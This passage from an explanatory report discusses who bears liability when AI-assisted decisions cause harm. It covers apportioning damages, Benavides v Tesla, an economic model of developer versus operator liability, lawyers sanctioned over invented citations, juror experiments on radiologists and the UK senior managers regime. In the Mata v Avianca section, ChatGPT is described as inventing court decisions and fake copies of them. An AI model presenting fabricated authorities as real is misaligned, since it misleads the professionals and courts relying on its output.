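| | Both can pay | Developer insolvent, joint and several liability | Developer insolvent, proportionate liability |
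|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | £500,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Hospital pays | £500,000 | £1,000,000 | £500,000 |
| Patient bears | £0 | £0 | £500,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the hospital is entitled to recover £500,000 from the developer but will get nothing. Under proportionate liability, the patient loses half of her compensation.

The best argument for joint and several liability is that the patient did nothing wrong and had no say in who supplied the tool, while the hospital could have checked the developer's finances or insisted on insurance. The best argument against it is that a hospital only 5% at fault might have to pay all the damages because it is the only party with money. That could make hospitals reluctant to buy from small companies, even when those companies have the best tools.

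English law normally uses joint and several liability when several parties cause the same indivisible injury. The new EU Directive requires it when more than one company in the supply chain is liable for the same damage. The Directive also lets member countries set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover anything because every liable company is insolvent.

California generally combines the two rules. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for financial losses, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. If the patient's losses were £600,000 for treatment and lost earnings and £400,000 for pain and suffering, the hospital would pay £800,000, which is the full £600,000 plus half of the £400,000. The patient would not recover the other £200,000.

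A Florida jury had to divide fault between a driver and a car manufacturer in *Benavides v Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car drove through a junction into a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

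In August 2025 the jury set compensation at $129 million and found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and not to compensate. Tesla's bill was therefore:

- share of the compensation: 33% × $129 million = $42.57 million
- punitive damages: $200 million
- total: $242.57 million.

Florida generally uses proportionate liability, so Tesla didn't owe McGee's share of $86.43 million. McGee had settled separately with the victims. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have claimed the whole $129 million from Tesla. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of Tesla's bill, so the jury's decision to award them affected the total much more than its division of fault did.

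Tesla said it would appeal the verdict, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn it. The jury could blame both the driver and the manufacturer, whereas after the Uber crash in Arizona only the person behind the wheel faced criminal charges.

### Whether making users pay prevents harm

Liability also affects what people do before anything goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on the economist Steven Shavell's principle that the loss should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that isn't liable will do too little. Both the developer and the hospital can make the scan tool safer, so both should bear some liability, but the principle doesn't show how to divide the loss between them.

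*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare holding the developer liable with holding the operator liable. The operator is an expert who must choose between a safe option and a risky one, and she can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The recommendation is sometimes a hallucination, which here means a random answer with no reliable basis. She can also pay to check it, but the check won't catch every hallucination. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, and the expert can't see how much it has invested.

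The numbers behind one of the paper's graphs illustrate this. Suppose the expert is a surgeon. The safe treatment is worth 0 to her and a risky operation is worth 4, but in 30% of cases the operation harms the patient by 20 and the surgeon's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

Suppose the AI recommends operating, but the surgeon finds out that the recommendation was a hallucination. She is back to the original 30% risk, and what she does next depends on who would pay for the harm:

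- if she is liable, she expects to lose 0.30 × (20 + 4) − 4 = 3.2 by operating, so she chooses the safe treatment
- if the developer is liable, she expects to gain 4 − 0.30 × 4 = 2.8, so she would rather operate.

With the developer liable, she has no reason to pay for a check, because she wants to operate whatever it finds. With herself liable, she will check a recommendation to operate if:

0.80 × (chance that the recommendation is a hallucination) × 3.2 > 0.2

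If the AI is reliable half the time, about 42% of its recommendations to operate are hallucinations. A check then saves the surgeon about 1.07 on average, well above the 0.2 she gives up to make it. If the AI is reliable 95% of the time, under 4% of those recommendations are hallucinations, and a check saves only about 0.09. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the surgeon does better to ignore the AI, and above it she does better to trust it without checking.

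If the surgeon is liable and the developer doesn't have to pay for any harm, the developer has no reason to improve the product. The surgeon can't see how much the developer has invested, so the developer can't charge her more for investing more. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better only if it gets the operator to check the AI when checking is worthwhile. Once the technology is reliable enough, developer liability is better, because it still rewards improvements and little is lost if nobody checks.

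In the model, better checking by users can lead a developer to build a less reliable system, because it reduces how much the developer saves by improving reliability. Suppose the developer is liable and raises the AI's reliability from 50% to 60%. If nobody checks the recommendations, the developer's expected liability falls by 0.30 per case. If surgeons still check to protect their reputations, and catch 80% of hallucinations, it falls by only 0.06.

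De Chiara and colleagues also consider two compromises. The first splits the liability, which gives each side some incentive but not the full one. The second makes the developer liable only if the expert checked the output. Experts then check too often, because checking protects them as well as the patient. A court would also have to establish that the expert really checked, and a copied form with a ticked box would be poor evidence of that.

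This theory has no data behind it and assumes that experts weigh costs and risks correctly. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many don't, and a reviewer who could lose her job for overriding a system may not respond to liability as the model predicts. The surgeon's catch rate also matters a great deal. With the same numbers, a check that caught less than about 11% of hallucinations would not be worth its cost, however unreliable the AI was. Where human review is that weak, making the operator pay would shift the cost of errors without preventing any, and making the developer liable is the better choice under the model.

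The conclusion also changes if buyers can see how accurate a system is. The developer can then charge more for a better product, and De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability gives both sides the right incentives. A hospital that has measured the tool's miss rate on its own scans is close to this position, because it can refuse a bad tool or pay extra for a good one. A small clinic that has to rely on the developer's accuracy claims can't tell which tools are good, so the case for making the developer bear the losses is stronger.

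## Holding individual professionals and managers to account

A hospital or its supplier may pay for a missed cancer, but the radiologist who passed the scan can still lose her licence to practise. There are four main ways in which a person, and not only an employer, has to answer for relying on AI:

| Route | Who can act | What the case depends on | What the person can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | The profession's regulator | Whether she fell seriously short of its standards, even if no harm followed | Her licence |
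| Negligence | The injured person | Whether she was careless and caused the harm | Money, though usually her employer's or insurer's |
| Duties to a court | The judge | Whether she misled the court or signed something she hadn't checked | A fine, costs, a referral to her regulator, or in the worst cases her liberty |
| A named manager's duties | A financial regulator | Whether she took reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area | A fine or a ban from the job |

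Whether it is fair to hold a professional responsible depends on whether she knew, or could easily have found out, that the AI system's output might be wrong, whether she had time to check it, and whether she could have refused to use it. An official with 96 seconds for each case may know that the system makes mistakes and still have no real chance of finding one.

Courts don't always consider these questions. In negligence cases, English courts judge a learner driver by the standard of a competent driver, and a junior doctor by the standard of a competent doctor in the same post. A professional can therefore be negligent without deserving much blame, which is easier to accept because her employer usually pays the damages. Disciplinary panels have more room to consider her workload and inexperience. The "reasonable steps" test for managers comes closest to the fairness test, since what is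 reasonable depends on what the manager could have known and done.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. One used ChatGPT for research, and the other signed the filing without checking it. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the filing relied on at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the judge questioned these decisions, the lawyers defended them and submitted "copies" that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

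The English High Court dealt with two similar cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that didn't exist, and the court did not accept her account of where they came from. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct was bad enough to justify proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but decided against them partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about who had supervised her. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had.

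Neither judgment stopped the problem. Charlotin's database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, according to the legal data company Vaquill AI. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day since then.

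Many of the 2,184 entries on the list do not involve a punished lawyer. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 entries record a professional sanction. The figures also don't measure how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings are free of errors or contain errors that went unnoticed.

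In American cases with a lawyer and a recorded payment, the median payment was $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v Wisnovsky*, where a filing had dropped the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the mistake.

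Responsibility is unusually easy to assign when a lawyer files citations to cases that AI invented. A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists, so checking 30 citations takes an hour at most. After three years of publicity, few lawyers can claim that they didn't know AI invents cases. The lawyer who signs a filing can also remove a citation from it.

Using a product designed for lawyers is no excuse. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. In *United States v Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using one such tool, CoCounsel, and the appeals court said the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology ...".

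A lawyer who cites a real case that doesn't support her argument is harder to judge, because she has to read the judgment to discover the mistake, and reading 30 long judgments could take days. The test is also less strict for people who represent themselves, since many have never had to look up a case.

### Doctors who can lose either way

A radiologist can't look up whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. If she follows an AI tool when it is wrong, the patient may say she should have thought for herself. But if she dismisses a tumour that the tool correctly flagged, the patient's lawyer can show a jury that the tool found it.

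Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors react in the journal *NEJM AI* (2025). 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that they recruited 1,334 adults living in the United States. Each participant read about an invented lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake stayed the same, but the researchers varied whether she had used AI, what it had found and whether the participant learned its error rate. These were the results for the brain bleed:

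| What the participants read | Share who would find the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| She didn't use AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and they learned its error rate | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found it, and they learned its error rate | 49% |

Overriding a correct AI clearly made the radiologist look worse than having no AI. Agreeing with a wrong one gave her little protection unless the participants knew how often it was wrong. Each group had only about 130 people, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The results for lung cancer followed the same pattern, but knowing the error rates made less difference.

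The invented hospital's tool shows why error rates matter. About 85% of its flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who overrides a flag is usually right. Suppose that in one year she overrides 400 flags after looking carefully at each scan, and four of those patients turn out to have cancer. She was right 99% of the time, but a jury would hear about only one of the four patients with cancer. The hospital can help her by measuring the tool's error rates and keeping the results. Otherwise she may protect herself by sending every flagged patient for a follow-up scan, which would require more scans than the hospital can offer.

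A later experiment with 282 people varied how many times the radiologist reviewed a scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes an invented case in which she missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she had reviewed it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points.

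Besides keeping them in practice, this is another reason for radiologists to record their own reading before they see the tool's flags. But the second look made no difference to the patient in the story, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. A hospital could easily adopt second looks that impress juries but find few extra cancers, so it should count how many they find.

Participants in both experiments read a short description and didn't have to persuade anyone else, whereas real jurors hear from expert witnesses and argue with one another. Many claims also settle before a trial. The radiologist had missed something in every case, so neither experiment covered a patient who had a needless operation because a radiologist believed a false alarm. In England a judge decides negligence claims against doctors by asking whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the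 same. A judge may give less weight than a jury to the fact that the machine was right, but these experiments can't show that.

Professionals could also be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it, according to a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce warning cited by Mishcon de Reya. For example, an auditor might check 200 of a company's 100,000 invoices by hand when most other auditors use software that screens them all. If she missed a fraud that the software would probably have caught, the client could argue that she had fallen below the profession's standard.

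The warning matters most where a tool is cheap, common and known to work. It would be unfair to apply the warning to a radiologist employed by a hospital that had decided not to buy the tool, because she could not have used it. A professional who does have the choice should write down why she used AI or didn't, since somebody may later question either decision.

### The manager whose name is on the chart

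A radiologist answers for the scans she reads, but someone else chose the AI tool she uses. British law requires financial firms to name in advance the managers responsible for decisions of that kind. This system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. A regulator can fine or ban her if the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this in 2016, so the regulator has to prove that they didn't.

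The case of Carlos Abarca suggests how this might apply to AI. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when it moved its customers to a new computer system and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB had checked them properly. No AI was involved, but a manager who accepts a developer's accuracy figures without a local test takes a similar risk.

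The regulators don't require firms to appoint a separate senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on the heads of operations and risk, but it warns that other managers, such as the one in charge of insurance claims, will probably also have to answer for AI used in their areas. David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that "somebody is on the hook". At the same hearing, recorded in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Tom Mutton of the Bank of England cited a survey in which only 34% of management felt they fully understood the models they were using. If that is right, many of the managers who must answer for AI lack the knowledge that the fairness test requires.

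In January 2026 the committee concluded that the regulators weren't doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. In July the Mills Review, led by an FCA executive director, found that the rules were sound but under strain, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). The review also recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies when several systems contribute to a decision, as Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports.

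The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. It contains 20 case studies and no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026). Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding how to oversee them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, one example of good practice is senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, with expert help where they need it.

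BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's findings explain little about what it expects. He has a point, because telling managers to take reasonable steps mostly repeats the rule. A detailed checklist might be worse, since managers could complete it without learning whether the system worked. But the FCA could say, for example, whether a manager may ever rely on a supplier's tests alone.

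An example from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard shows how uncertain a manager's personal culpability can be. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after experts warn her that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases. She adds imperfect safeguards. Customers get a decision in two days instead of a month, and 95% of them get the same result as before. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that she isn't personally culpable, but that the point is arguable under the current rules.

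She probably acted reasonably when she approved the tool, but her conduct afterwards matters more. At a failure rate of 5%, a random sample of 59 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If she had someone check such a sample in the first week, she would very likely have learned of the problem before it reached most of those customers. If nobody checked for six months, it is much harder to say that she took reasonable steps.

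### Whether to name one person

Naming a manager as responsible for an AI system gives her a reason to ask for test results before her firm buys it. When a company is fined, the cost falls mainly on its shareholders, who probably had nothing to do with the decision, but the FCA doesn't let firms or insurers pay a manager's fine. A named manager also gives regulators and customers someone to question. This is close to Thompson's idea of appointing overseers in advance.

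The same pressure can make her too cautious. She may get little credit if a good tool saves customers weeks of waiting, but a bad one could end her career. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee seems to have heard evidence that fear of personal liability is holding back the use of AI in some areas. She may also spend money on consultants' reports that show she was careful, when the same money would have paid for a better test.

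People who fear punishment also hide mistakes. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester, made serious errors in treating a six-year-old boy who died in 2011. Her hospital was short of staff that day, and a computer failure delayed test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and in 2018 the High Court struck her off the medical register, though the Court of Appeal reversed that decision a few months later. Many British doctors said afterwards that they were afraid to write honestly about their errors. A hospital needs honest reports of errors to find out how its scan tool fails.

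The person with the least power may be blamed. In *People v Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered before a hearing that ChatGPT had invented cases in his filing. He didn't tell the court, and he falsely blamed a legal intern. An organisation can legally shift blame in advance, for example through a hospital policy stating that "the radiologist remains responsible for every AI output". Such a policy is easy to write, but it doesn't give the radiologist any more time to read each scan.

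Whether naming someone is a good idea therefore depends mostly on who is named. The people named under the senior managers regime generally control budgets and can stop a project. RICS requires a named surveyor to accept responsibility for using an output, but she may have had no say in which system her firm bought. If a firm names someone who couldn't have prevented the harm, it has created a moral crumple zone.

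The hospital should name its medical director as the person who answers for the decision to buy the tool and keep using it, because she can pay for a local test or switch the tool off. The radiologist should answer for her own reading of a scan, provided she had enough time to do it properly. The hospital should remain liable to patients in either case, so that it gains nothing by finding an individual to blame.

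### What to settle before signing

A professional has the most bargaining power before she agrees to sign off on a system's output. The radiologist should first ask the hospital for the results of the local test, including how often the tool misses cancers on the old scanners and how certain that figure is. She should also ask it to tell her about every update. If the hospital has no local results, she has a good reason not to sign yet.

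Next she should agree how much time she will have for each scan. If she reads 60 scans in a four-hour session, she has four minutes for each. If reading each scan first without the tool and then again with its flags takes six minutes, she can read only 40. The hospital would then have to accept longer waiting lists or hire more radiologists, and it should decide which before the tool arrives.

She also needs the right to override the tool, or to decline to sign an output she can't assess, without asking a manager first. Her contract or the hospital's policy should grant that right and rule out targets for agreeing with the tool, like those the nH Predict coordinators reportedly had to meet.

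A professional should also check what her insurance covers. In England, the NHS covers its staff for negligence claims by patients but not for the cost of defending themselves before the General Medical Council, so many doctors pay for separate cover. A self-employed lawyer or surveyor should ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers work done with AI. These policies usually cover only claims made while they are in force, so she may need to keep paying for cover after she retires.

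A trainee probably can't insist on any of this. She can still email her concerns to whoever approved the system and keep a copy. If something goes wrong, a disciplinary panel can then see what she knew, whom she told and what they did about it.
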